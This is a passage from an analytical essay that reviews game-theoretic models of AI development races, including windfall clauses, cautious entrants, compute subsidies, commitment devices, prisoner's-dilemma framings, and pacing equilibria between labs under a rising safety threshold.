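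Fear of accidents therefore makes a team less dangerous as a follower, but distrust of its rivals makes it more dangerous, and many people who found or join a safety-minded lab presumably feel both. Distrust can also lead a developer to deploy early because it trusts itself more than its rivals, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the "Saviour's Trap". Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmities above 1, at which a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's triumph. Under these rules, such enmities would not make a follower any less careful, since a follower with an enmity of 1 already takes no precautions.

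Emery-Xu and colleagues trace enmity to two sources, existing rivalry and the size of the advantage at stake. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if it had been competing with Britain instead of Germany. But even bitter rivals have little reason to take risks to build a new fighter jet first, because losing that race would do them little harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues also let states differ in how bad they consider a disaster, and suggest that democracies consider it worse than autocracies do. The race becomes safer, or at least no more dangerous, when states consider a disaster worse on average. But a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy. This result compares races between two competitors, so it supports replacing a careless competitor with a careful one, but not adding a third.

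The definition of caution also matters in a related model. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) let competitors divide computing power between safety and performance, and ask which competitor a sponsor should help with cheaper computing. One kind of safety-conscious competitor believes that safety takes a lot of computing power. If only the winner can cause a disaster, helping this competitor is better than helping its rival, as long as their beliefs differ enough. Helping a competitor that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes the race more dangerous.

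The other kind of cautious team considers a disaster worse than its rival does. In many of the settings that Jensen and colleagues tried, helping the less cautious rival was safer than helping this team. Helping the cautious team leads its rival to cut corners on safety to keep up, whereas helping the rival lets it take more care, and the cautious team cuts few corners in response. These findings are patterns rather than theorems, because they come from computing equilibria at many chosen settings.

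### Lowering the rivals' enmity

Followers' enmity limits the leader's safety, so an entrant might do more good by making its rivals mind losing less than by taking precautions itself. It could try a windfall clause, a pledge to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed the idea in *The Windfall Clause* (2019) and wanted firms to sign before any of them had a serious prospect of earning such profits.

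In the version that Bova and colleagues analyse, the winner gives away a share τ of the prize. Each firm rates these donations on a scale w from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

In the base case the gap is 0.2, so enmity has to fall from 1 to 0.2 before the leader can take full precautions. If w = 0.5, a pledge of 89 percent lowers it that far. The leader's payoff rises from 0.2 to 0.56, even though it gives most of the prize away, and the second team's rises from zero to 0.44. Bova and colleagues find that whenever some clause would benefit the leader, its best choice is the smallest pledge that secures full safety. In the base case, some clause benefits the leader as long as w is at most 0.83.

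Firms can gain more from a clause when another competitor enters. At µ = 2 and e = 0.5, their formulas imply that two firms that don't yet know their capabilities would both gain from pledging the whole prize if w is below about 0.42. With three firms, the limit rises to 0.54 because the race they would avoid is more dangerous. But every competitor has to sign, so each entrant could also block the clause. A cautious entrant helps if it signs readily and persuades others to sign.

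The entrant could also make a pledge alone, a case Bova and colleagues don't consider. Suppose a flexible entrant leads by 0.3 and promises 70 percent of its winnings to causes that the incumbents value as highly as their own profit. Their enmity towards the entrant falls from 1 to 0.3. The entrant can now take full precautions, and the risk falls from 70 percent to zero. If the incumbents value the causes only half as highly, the risk is 54 percent. The pledge doesn't reduce the incumbents' enmity towards each other, so it helps little if one of them is ahead.

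All of this requires rivals to believe the promise. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a firm with a windfall might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. They also expect a firm that is already ahead to want a smaller pledge, though it would usually still prefer the original clause to none. Larks (2023), in *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics*, objects that the clause would mainly benefit the firms' managers and concentrate wealth and power in their hands. If so, the decision-makers would have more to gain from winning, and their enmity could rise.

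### Merging and splitting

Armstrong and colleagues advise merging teams rather than dividing them, and they treat a merger as one team fewer in the average race. When capabilities are known, the effect also depends on which teams merge. With teams at capabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 and an enmity of 1, the leader is ahead by 0.1 and the risk is 90 percent. If the top two merge and the combined team stays at 0.6, the lead grows to 0.2 and the risk falls to 80 percent. If the two followers merge and reach 0.58 together, the lead shrinks to 0.02 and the risk rises to 98 percent. OpenAI promised in 2018 to assist a safety-conscious project that was close to success, which would be a risk-reducing merger if that project was in the lead.

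The same calculation works for a split, although the model has no rule for how the capability divides. Suppose some of the leader's staff leave to found a new team. The leader falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and the newcomer starts at 0.2 and doesn't try to overtake anyone. The newcomer is harmless, but the second team is now only 0.1 behind the leader, so the risk rises from 80 to 90 percent. If the staff had left the second team instead, lowering it from 0.4 to 0.3, the gap would have widened and the risk would have fallen to 70 percent.

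A split also changes the team that loses people. Suppose the second team's more cautious members had kept its enmity at 0.5, which allowed the leader a safety level of 0.4. When they leave, the team's enmity rises to 0.8 and its capability falls to 0.3. The risk rises only from 60 to about 63 percent, because the team is now weaker as well as more hostile. Once the team hires replacements and its capability returns to 0.4, the risk is 75 percent.

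If OpenAI was the leader when Anthropic's founders left, their departure at first raises the risk in the model. To bring the risk below its original 80 percent, the new lab would have to lead every other team, including OpenAI, by more than the old gap of 0.2.

### When luck also decides who wins

Several of these results are so sharp because the team with the highest score always wins. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' version, a higher score only improves a team's odds. Their version has two competitors, but the formula extends naturally to three. Each team's chance of winning, P, is its exp(mk) divided by the sum of exp(mk) over all teams, where k is a team's score and m is the decisiveness of the race.

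At e = 1 a team's payoff is sP. Cutting safety by a tiny ε raises P by εmP(1 − P), and each extra win is worth s. The cost is εP, because the team's AI is now less safe in the cases where it would have won anyway. Setting gain equal to cost gives

s = 1/(m(1 − P)),

up to the ceiling of 1. Solving this for all the teams at once gives the right-hand column below. The incumbents are again at 0.6 and 0.4, and a flexible entrant follows the same formula as they do.

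| Entrant | Risk if the highest score always wins | Risk with luck (m = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 58% |
| Ordinary, midway between the incumbents | 90% | 69% |
| Rigid, level with the leader | 80% | 57% |
| Rigid, 0.3 ahead | 80% | 54% |
| Rigid, 0.9 ahead | 90% | 28% |
| Flexible, 0.9 ahead | 10% | 31% |
| Rigid, 1 ahead | 0% | 22% |

A rigid entrant that is far ahead does harm almost only when luck plays no part in the race. At m = 5 it wins 62 percent of the time and makes the race much safer. Even at m = 50, where luck matters little, it lowers the risk from 84 to 69 percent. Luck also removes the flexible entrant's large advantage over the rigid one, which is slightly safer at m = 5.

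A rigid entrant level with the leader does reduce the risk, but only slightly. It wins about 4 percent of the time, which would lower the risk by 2.4 percentage points if the incumbents didn't react. But its presence reduces their chances of winning, so they cut their precautions a little, and the risk falls by only 0.8 points.

Luck also makes the leader's own enmity affect the risk. A leader that might lose anyway has less reason to skimp on safety if it doesn't mind losing. With no entrant and m = 5, halving the leader's enmity to 0.5 raises its safety from 0.48 to 0.6 and lowers the risk from 58 to 50 percent. Under the 2013 rules, the same change would have no effect. In both versions, an ordinary entrant close to the leader makes the race more dangerous, and lower enmity among followers makes it safer.

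The first of these depends on another assumption, that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) drops this assumption. Players choose how far to loosen the restraints on their technology, and looser restraints improve their odds of winning. The chance of disaster depends only on the most reckless player, whether or not it wins. A player more careful than the most reckless one therefore reduces its own odds of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium all players, including a cautious entrant, choose the same restraints, and the player keenest to win determines how strict these can be.

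In Polborn's numerical example, adding a cautious third player lowers the calculated risk of disaster from 42 percent to 39 percent. The example assumes that a disaster is ten times as bad for each player as winning is good, and that a small advantage greatly raises the chance of winning. With more rivals, a little extra recklessness is less likely to win the contest, but a disaster is almost as bad for the player as before. In the 2013 model, by contrast, a team's carelessness hurts it only if it wins, so each extra team reduces the harm a team can expect from being careless.

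Polborn's result describes the safest equilibrium and holds as long as no player values winning more than it fears disaster. There is always another equilibrium in which nobody shows any restraint. If loosening restraints costs money, a player that cares much less about winning may also stay more careful than the rest. An entrant keener to win than the incumbents has the opposite effect from a cautious one. If it values winning twice as much as they do, the risk in the same example rises to 56 percent.

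## Models of firms that divide resources between speed and safety

The 2013 model deducts points from a team's score for taking precautions, but a real firm has to spend computing power, staff and money that it could have used to get ahead. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this choice directly. Firms race to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. Doom hurts every firm, including any that stayed out of the race.

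### Dividing a fixed pool among more firms

When more firms split a fixed pool of resources, each puts a larger share of its portion into speed. AGI then comes sooner and is more likely to be disastrous. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that firms expect to gain from AGI when there are fewer than a critical number of them. With more firms than that, they still race even though they expect AGI to leave them worse off.

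A small example reproduces these results. The numbers in the rest of this section are new calculations, not the economists' own. As in the first section's two-lab game, winning is worth 10, losing is worth 0, and a disaster is worth −10 to every firm. A firm that puts a share v of its resources into speed has a probability v of causing a disaster if it wins. AGI would take one year on average if the industry put all its resources into speed, and four years if it put in a quarter. Firms discount future payoffs by 10 percent a year.

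A firm that reaches AGI expects 10(1 − v) − 10v, or 10 − 20v. Its chance of getting there in any given month is proportional to v, so it cares about v(10 − 20v), which grows at a rate of 10 − 40v as the firm shifts resources into speed. But reaching AGI also ends the race, and the firm gives up whatever it expected from carrying on. Call that expected payoff U. The firm stops adding speed when 10 − 40v = U, which gives

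v = (10 − U)/40.

A firm is careful when its prospects are good and hurries when they are poor. The following results come from solving the model for equal firms that share the same pool.

| Firms | Share put into speed (equals the risk of disaster) | Average wait for AGI | Each firm's expected payoff when AGI arrives | Risk if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 6.9 years | 7.1 | 11.6% |
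| 2 | 22.1% | 4.5 years | 1.7 | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 4.0 years | 0 | 25.0% |
| 4 | 26.5% | 3.8 years | −0.8 | 26.8% |
| 5 | 27.3% | 3.7 years | −1.3 | 27.8% |

A lone firm loses only time by being careful. If it has a rival, caution can also make it lose the prize, and the rival's recklessness can harm it however careful it is. As in the 2013 model, the second firm adds the most risk and each later one adds less.

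The critical number here is three. With four firms, all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI. But if one withdraws and the others carry on as before, its expected payoff, discounted to the present, falls from −0.6 to −1.8, because it still bears the risk and can no longer win. Dziuda gives the same reasoning in an account of the paper by the University of Chicago's school of public policy (UChicago Harris, 2026). Since a catastrophe would affect firms whether or not they take part, "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". The critical number is 2 plus the ratio of the prize's value to the loss from a disaster. If a disaster were five times as bad, the critical number would be 2.2, and even three firms would race when all of them would be better off if nobody built AGI.

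UChicago Harris suggests this explains why some heads of AI companies warn about the technology while investing billions in it. Bueno de Mesquita adds that such companies may sincerely want regulation, since a rule that binds everyone relieves the pressure to keep pace. The explanation is plausible, but the behaviour doesn't prove it, because an executive who expected AGI to be very profitable and only slightly dangerous would also race and might also ask for rules.

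### When more resources make the race safer

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk when the number of firms is below the critical number and raises the risk when it is above, as the last column of the table shows.

In the example, the reason is that firms care when AGI arrives. A firm that expects to gain from AGI is impatient for it. Extra resources shorten the wait, so impatience matters less and the firm can put a larger share into safety. A firm that expects to lose from AGI holds back a little to postpone it. When its rivals have more resources, AGI is coming soon whatever the firm does, so holding back delays it less and the firm speeds up.

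This complicates proposals to limit access to computing power. A limit always delays AGI in this model, but in an industry with few firms it can also make AGI more dangerous. Dziuda suggests restricting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, so that they have enough resources for both safety and new capabilities. The effect on risk may be small, though. In the example, with two or more firms, doubling every firm's resources roughly halves the wait for AGI but changes the risk by less than a percentage point.

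The model also assumes that more safety must mean less speed. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, adds a third use of computing power, serving customers. A lab can then free computing power for safety research by serving customers less, without slowing its capability research. In Gan's baseline simulation, doing this early in a period of rapid progress cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. That is within one percentage point of the result from the best rule tested that also slowed capability research. But in Gan's model, a regulator limits how much service customers lose. A lab that made the same choice alone would give up income that its rivals could use against it.

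### A promise that slows rivals down

According to UChicago Harris, a firm can sometimes benefit from committing to slower, safer development. If it convinces its competitors that it will invest more in safety, they should slow down too, and everyone may end up better off.

The formula above shows why rivals would respond this way. Suppose two firms each put 22.1 percent of their resources into speed and each have an expected payoff of 1.16. If firm A commits to 19 percent instead, firm B becomes more likely to win, and a win by A becomes less likely to end in disaster. Both changes improve B's prospects, so it has less reason to hurry and cuts its share to 21.4 percent. The risk of disaster falls from 22.1 to 20.3 percent.

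| A's share for speed | B's share for speed | Risk of disaster | A's payoff | B's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22.1% (no commitment) | 22.1% | 22.1% | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 19% | 21.4% | 20.3% | 1.19 | 1.43 |
| 15% | 20.6% | 18.2% | 1.13 | 1.77 |
| 10% | 19.5% | 16.3% | 0.85 | 2.20 |

Both firms gain from the mild commitment, but B gains much more. A is worse off than before if it commits to less than about 16 percent. A firm that only wants profit would therefore promise at most a little restraint, while a firm that cares about the risk for its own sake might promise more and accept the loss.

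The promise works only if B believes it, and A has a reason to break it. Once B has slowed to 21.4 percent, A's best choice is to return to about 22 percent. If B foresees this, it never slows down. In this example, a commitment makes sense even though the competitor stays ahead, because it only has to make the competitor ease off somewhat. The Anthropic executive quoted in the previous section, by contrast, saw no sense in committing alone while competitors race on.

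That depends on rivals being able to adjust by degrees. In the first section's two-lab game with a 20 percent risk, a lab could only hurry or be careful, and one lab's commitment left its rival hurrying. The abstract of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* likewise makes a limited claim, listing commitment devices among the measures that can improve welfare "in some environments".

### A cautious entrant, public or private

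The same list includes a government-sponsored project that, as UChicago Harris describes it, puts safety ahead of speed. The project would offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private competitors to be more careful. This is the closest Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues come to considering a cautious entrant, but their entrant is a public body, whereas a private one has to raise money and usually earn it back.

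The example can include both kinds of safety-minded entrant. Two equal firms are already racing when a third competitor of the same size joins. In some cases it brings its own resources, and in others it takes them from the incumbents, so that the same pool is divided three ways. The cautious private entrant counts a disaster as −50 instead of −10 and is free to choose its speed. The public project commits to putting 10 percent of its resources into speed.

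| Third competitor | Incumbents' share for speed | Entrant's share for speed | Risk of disaster | Average wait for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.1% | – | 22.1% | 4.5 years |
| Ordinary firm, own resources | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 2.7 years |
| Ordinary firm, incumbents' resources | 25.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 4.0 years |
| Cautious firm, own resources | 23.4% | 13.8% | 21.2% | 3.3 years |
| Cautious firm, incumbents' resources | 23.6% | 13.2% | 21.3% | 5.0 years |
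| Public project, own resources, incumbents gain nothing if it succeeds | 23.0% | 10.0% | 20.7% | 3.6 years |
| Public project, own resources, incumbents gain 5 if it succeeds | 21.1% | 10.0% | 19.0% | 3.8 years |

Adding the cautious firm lowers the risk by only about one percentage point. The firm sometimes wins in place of a more reckless one, which reduces the risk, but its entry also makes the prize harder to win, so the incumbents put more into speed. Given its fear of disaster, the cautious firm would put only 8.3 percent of its resources into speed if it expected to break even. But it thinks its rivals are likely to cause a disaster, so it expects to do very badly and puts more into speed to reduce their chance of winning.

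Where the entrant gets its resources hardly affects the risk in this example, but it changes when AGI arrives by almost two years. If its people and computers come from the incumbents, AGI arrives half a year later than it would without the entrant. If they are new to the industry, AGI arrives more than a year sooner. Anthropic has moved from the first case towards the second. The example doesn't count extra time before AGI as a benefit in itself. If outside researchers or governments could use an extra year to make AGI safer, a one-point reduction in risk might not make up for losing that year.

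The two rows for the public project show that incumbents slow down only if they expect a higher payoff from the public project winning than from the race they are already in. With two firms, each expects 1.16 from the race. If the public project wins and its success is worth nothing to them, each expects −1, so both speed up. If its success is worth 5 to each of them, perhaps because the government licenses the technology cheaply, each expects 3.5 and slows down. With five firms, the added competition lowers each firm's expected payoff from the race to about −0.9, so a public project with a 5 percent risk of disaster would slow them down even if its success were worth nothing to them.

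These figures depend on the assumed payoffs and on a simple link between speed and risk, so only the direction of each effect is informative. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calibrates a related model to a period of rapid AI progress.

### Cheaper computing for one firm or for all

Jensen and colleagues, whose results on helping safety-conscious competitors appeared in the previous section, let firms buy as much computing power as they like and ask what happens when its price changes. In their model, performance p and safety s depend on the computing power devoted to each:

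p = B × (computing power for performance)^β

s = A × (computing power for safety)^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that a firm does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means a 20 percent risk. A firm's chance of winning is its performance divided by the total performance of all firms. The exponents α and β measure how much safety and performance improve with more computing power, and θ measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable.

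If a firm doubles both kinds of spending, its performance rises by a factor of 2^β and its safety changes by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, safety improves if θ is below 1 and worsens if θ is above 1. At θ = 0.5, odds of a safe outcome that start at 4 rise to about 4.8, and the risk falls from 20 to 17 percent. At θ = 1.5, the odds fall to about 3.4 and the risk rises to 23 percent. Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition applies when identical firms choose their spending freely. Cheaper computing makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β and safer if θ is less.

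Whether resources help depends on the technology in Jensen and colleagues' model, and on the number of firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. These findings are compatible because the models make different assumptions. Jensen and colleagues allow for the possibility that more capable systems are harder to make safe, and their firms pay for computing power instead of dividing a fixed budget.

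A large enough discount on computing for a single firm makes disaster very unlikely, because the other firms can no longer compete and the favoured firm can spend freely on safety. A smaller discount can do harm, because it may bring the firm into closer competition without giving it a decisive lead. This resembles the 2013 model, in which an entrant needs a large lead before it can be careful and still win. Cloud providers already offer such discounts, and Jensen and colleagues cite OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft as an example.

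The result depends on the firm wanting only to win. If it also valued having a more capable system, or having one sooner, it might spend the discount on performance instead. Firms in the model also cannot enter or leave the race, so the model can help decide who should back an existing cautious firm, but not whether someone should found one.

Jensen and colleagues also ask which firm to help if one is better at turning computing power into performance. When θ is high, meaning safety is expensive, helping the stronger firm is safer than helping the weaker one because a wider gap reduces the competitive pressure on the leader. At the highest values they tested, helping neither firm was safer still. When θ is low and any firm can cause a disaster, helping the weaker firm is better, because both firms are willing to invest in safety and a wide gap would push the weaker one to invest less. A cautious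 entrant that starts out behind is therefore a better candidate for support when safety is cheap than when it is expensive.

### Would a cautious firm enter at all?

Most race models begin with the competitors already in place. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, ask which teams would choose to compete when the winner takes everything and the losers can't recover their costs. If a team invests x and its rival invests y, its chance of winning is

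a × x/(b + x + y),

where a is the highest chance it could ever have and b measures how hard the research is. Each team tries to maximize its chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. With a prize worth 1 and a cost of k per unit of investment, what matters is a/k − b, the team's "competition coefficient". Only the team with the highest coefficient enters, or several teams if they tie.

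Suppose b is 1 and k is 0.1 for both teams, while a is 0.8 for the strong team and 0.6 for the weak one. Their coefficients are 7 and 5. The strong team invests 7, wins with probability 0.7 and just breaks even. For the weak team, each unit of investment would cost 0.1 and add at most 0.075 to its chance of winning, so it invests nothing.

A cautious entrant that matched the strong team, except for precautions that raised its costs by 30 percent, would have a coefficient of 5.2. It would stay out too, unless its backers were willing to lose money. If the strong team wanted profit instead of the best chance of winning, it would invest less and leave room for others. In this example, it would invest only 1.5, and the weak team would enter with 3.5.

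Naudé and Dimitri conclude that the number of teams is unlikely ever to be large, which they find reassuring in light of the 2013 model. They put the number of serious contenders in 2018 at about half a dozen at most. Their model has no safety choice, so it can't show whether those few teams would be careful. It also leaves out the motive that Dziuda describes, because a team that stays out gets zero whatever happens. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a team that stays out can still suffer from someone else's disaster, which makes staying out less attractive.

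They recommend taxing AI and having governments buy AI research, partly to coordinate the teams. They also consider a second prize for a useful system that falls short of AGI. Today's AI companies earn billions from such systems. The second prize encourages teams to invest more, which raises the chance that somebody reaches AGI and, in their view, makes public control more urgent.

### When customers pay for safety

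Competition often makes products safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) studies a provider that sells access to a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If an agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency's reputation suffers. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training, which reduces such accidents.

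Competition pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The provider also invests more when it has more business customers, because one round of training benefits all of them and the provider can recover part of that benefit through its fees.

The provider may still invest too little. Suppose a round of training costs $3 million and saves each of ten agencies $500,000. The total saving is $5 million, so the training is worth doing. But if the provider can recover only 40 percent of the saving, it earns $2 million and doesn't run the training. With twenty agencies, it would earn $4 million and run it.

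Not every kind of competition improves safety in Tsoy's model. When the agencies' services become more alike, the agencies compete harder, and a provider that charges by usage invests less in safety. When there are few agencies, adding more can lower the total spent on safety, because each one earns less and cuts back on its own training. In an extension that Tsoy sketches, competition among the providers lowers their fees but leaves their safety investment unchanged, so a cautious new AI lab would not make the others safer just by competing with them for customers.

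Tsoy's model and the AGI race model lead to opposite conclusions about competition because they assume that different parties bear the harm. In Tsoy's model, a customer such as a travel agency suffers from its own chatbot's mistakes, so it will pay for a safer one, and the provider earns money from safety. In the AGI race, a disaster hurts every firm, whoever caused it, and extra safety only slows a firm down. Tsoy also assumes that additional safety training never makes an AI model less useful, and excludes catastrophic risks from the analysis.

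*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) makes a similar distinction within the AI industry. It argues that fierce competition should lead firms to invest considerably in preventing many types of accident, and that this work is hard to tell apart from improving the product. But it also argues that the leading firms neglect the research needed to understand and prevent rare catastrophes. Part of its evidence is a growing number of reports that firms have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities. These reports are suggestive, but they don't measure how much the firms invest.

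In Jensen and colleagues' model, the parameter θ is high when making a capable system safe is expensive, and low or even negative when only safe systems perform well in the market. Their example of the second case is the self-driving car, which few people would buy if it weren't safe. A cautious lab can also earn money from reliability, but it will find it harder to sell protection against a catastrophe, since a customer who pays for a safer model is still exposed to the risks from other labs' models.

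## Games over time in which rivals can watch each other and slow down

In most of the models so far, competitors decide once how careful to be. Real labs can speed up, slow down or stop at any time, and they can react when a rival does. A lab might hold back because it expects its rivals to hold back for as long as it does. Whether this restraint can last depends on what a lab would gain by speeding up.

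### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People who doubt that labs or countries could agree to slow down often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, racing is each player's best choice whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. In a coordination game, each player's best choice is to match the other, so mutual restraint and mutual racing can both last. The first section's two-lab game is a prisoner's dilemma when hurrying carries a 20 percent risk of disaster and a coordination game when it carries 30 percent, with the switch at 25 percent.

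*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) finds a similar switch in a model of two countries. Each develops AGI at either a baseline or an accelerated pace. The first to succeed gets A and the other gets B. If only one accelerates, the other still comes first with probability x < 0.5. If either accelerates, both lose c because of the added danger. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from 0.5 to 1 − x, which is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if this gain is larger than c and a coordination game if it is smaller. With A − B = 10 and x = 0.2, the gain is 3, so mutual restraint is stable once c exceeds 3.

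*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, assumes starker stakes. If both sides pause, nobody builds the AI and nothing changes. A side that builds alone wins W with probability 1 − q and causes a disaster worth −D with probability q, so it prefers to match its rival's pause if q is greater than W/(W + D). This threshold is 10 percent if disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%". In this model, the threshold reaches 50 percent only if disaster is no worse than winning is good.

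The harm from losing doesn't affect the threshold, because a side whose rival has paused can't lose. But it does make pausing a worse choice if the rival keeps building, so each side needs some assurance that the other will pause. Suppose losing is as bad as winning is good, and disaster is nine times as bad. At a 20 percent risk of disaster, a side should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 44 percent likely to pause. At a 12 percent risk, that likelihood would have to be at least 81 percent.

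A commenter on the post objected that winning could be as good as disaster is bad, for instance to a leader who hopes AI will end ageing. The threshold also applies to each side separately. If one lab puts the risk at 20 percent and its rival puts it at 5 percent, the rival will build regardless of what the first lab does. Mutual restraint is therefore stable only if a cautious lab's rivals believe in the danger too. This fits the argument in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) that going fast isn't clearly good for a developer even on selfish grounds.

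In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states, one of which starts ahead. Each state either races, accepting a 15 percent risk of disaster if it wins, or pauses. Pausing here means taking full precautions and progressing more slowly, so a state that pauses can still win. The main variable, C, is how bad a loss of control would be relative to the value of a safe win.

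When two equal states compete for a winner-takes-all prize and luck matters little, the formulas give three outcomes. Both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, either outcome is stable, so the result depends on trust. A fourth outcome appears when one state is well ahead. If the leader would win 88 percent of the time at equal precautions, then for C between 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader's restraint raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent, but it also lowers the total risk to about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced.

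Roussel and colleagues give both states the same C. If two otherwise equal competitors have different values of C, the same formulas show how much the more cautious one must fear disaster before it acts differently. A lab with C = 5 still races against a rival with C = 1, which always races. A lab with C = 10 takes full precautions against that rival, but it wins only 18 percent of the time, and the risk of disaster falls only from 15 to 12 percent.

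Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom the LessWrong post also quotes, thinks any deal would be unstable because one side could easily race ahead before the other reacted. None of these games can test that objection, but Abraham and colleagues come closer by repeating their game until AGI arrives. Under what game theorists call a grim trigger, both countries stay at the baseline pace until one accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently.

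With the earlier gain of 3 and a shared cost of 2, the single game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, a cheating country gets its head start only if AGI arrives in the round when it cheats. After that, both countries race and both bear the cost. If both paces earn the same profits before AGI, restraint holds as long as the chance of AGI in any one round is below two-thirds. A round is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and respond, so Aschenbrenner's objection is strongest if a decisive breakthrough could come within that time. Abraham and colleagues therefore stress verification.

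### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the two-firm model from the first section, has no rounds. A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, which range from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). The safety threshold rises at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. Once the more capable firm passes the threshold, both firms face a hazard that depends on how far above it that firm is. A pause doesn't end the danger at once, because existing systems stay above the threshold until it catches up.

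Until a disaster, firm i earns profit at the rate

exp(αAᵢ − βAⱼ),

where Aᵢ is its own capability, Aⱼ is its rival's, and α is larger than β. The firm adds up these profits, discounts them at a rate r and weights them by the chance that no disaster has happened yet.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategies. A firm that follows the racing strategy always goes at full speed. What a firm does under the pacing strategy depends on its position:

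- If it is behind, it races to catch up.
- If it is ahead, it may race a little further, but it then holds back until its rival catches up. It pauses while above the threshold and moves at speed g once on it.
- If the firms are level, they race while below the threshold and move with it once they reach it. If they are slightly above it, they pause. If they are far above it, they race.

Which strategy can last depends on how the cost of slowing down compares with the benefit of avoiding the hazard, both when a firm slows alone and when its rival slows too. Slowing from full speed to g costs a firm (1 − g)α in profit growth. If its rival also slows, the firm regains (1 − g)β, so the net cost is (1 − g)(α − β). Fudenberg and Koh summarize a hazard that changes over time with the effective hazard, the constant rate that would make permanent racing worth the same to a firm.

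If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), firms lose more than they gain even from a joint slowdown, and only racing is an equilibrium. If it is above (1 − g)α, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even against a rival that never does, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. Between the two cutoffs, both are equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. These values of α and β imply high stakes, since one unit of time at full speed multiplies a firm's profit by 7.4 and divides its rival's by 2.7.

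Even when the hazard is low, a disaster eventually happens if the firms race forever. They accept this because the profits arrive earlier. If they discount the future heavily enough, every equilibrium in the low region that starts with the firms level on the threshold is a permanent race, even when they can use cleverer strategies such as threats based on past behaviour. Patience, a higher hazard and faster progress in safety all favour pacing.

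Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle region with an effective hazard of 0.9. The leader is on the threshold with a small lead of 0.1. If it slows to speed g, the follower catches up after 0.2 units of time. Slowing down is worth 0.340 to the leader if the follower races on after catching up, compared with 0.345 for racing at once. If the follower instead holds to the threshold, their formulas give a value of 0.370 for slowing down. The leader should therefore slow down if it thinks the follower is more than about 17 percent likely to hold back after catching up.

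Even when pacing is an equilibrium, firms that start too far above the threshold won't slow down. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, two evenly matched firms pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time. Otherwise, the lost growth and continued danger during the wait outweigh the benefit of pausing, so both keep racing. An agreement to pace would therefore be easiest to sustain before capabilities had moved far beyond safety.

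Profit-seeking firms can also cooperate in a way that leaves some risk of disaster. For some payoffs, Fudenberg and Koh find an equilibrium in which the firms take turns developing above the threshold, and both earn more than they would from pacing.

### Progress that rivals can't see

Labs' internal systems are usually stronger than the ones they have released. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a fixed lag between building a system and deploying it. In their model, profits, danger and the rival's knowledge all depend on deployed systems. A firm that breaks an agreement to slow down can then race unseen for the length of the lag. By the time its rival responds, the firm has a lasting lead.

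The table gives the longest lag at which rivals can sustain pacing. The figures are new calculations from their formulas, using the values of α, β and g above, a discount rate of 3 and a hazard that is constant above the threshold.

| Hazard | Which strategies are equilibria with no lag | Longest lag that pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Racing | None |
| 0.6 | Racing and pacing | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | Racing and pacing | 0.35 |
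| 0.9 | Racing and pacing | 0.61 |
| 1.2 | Pacing | Any |

At a hazard of 0.6, a disaster takes about 1.7 units of time on average, but the firms must see each other's progress within 0.09 units to deter cheating. Just above the lower cutoff, even a brief head start makes cheating worthwhile. Above the upper cutoff, racing is too dangerous to be worthwhile even with a head start, so secrecy doesn't matter.

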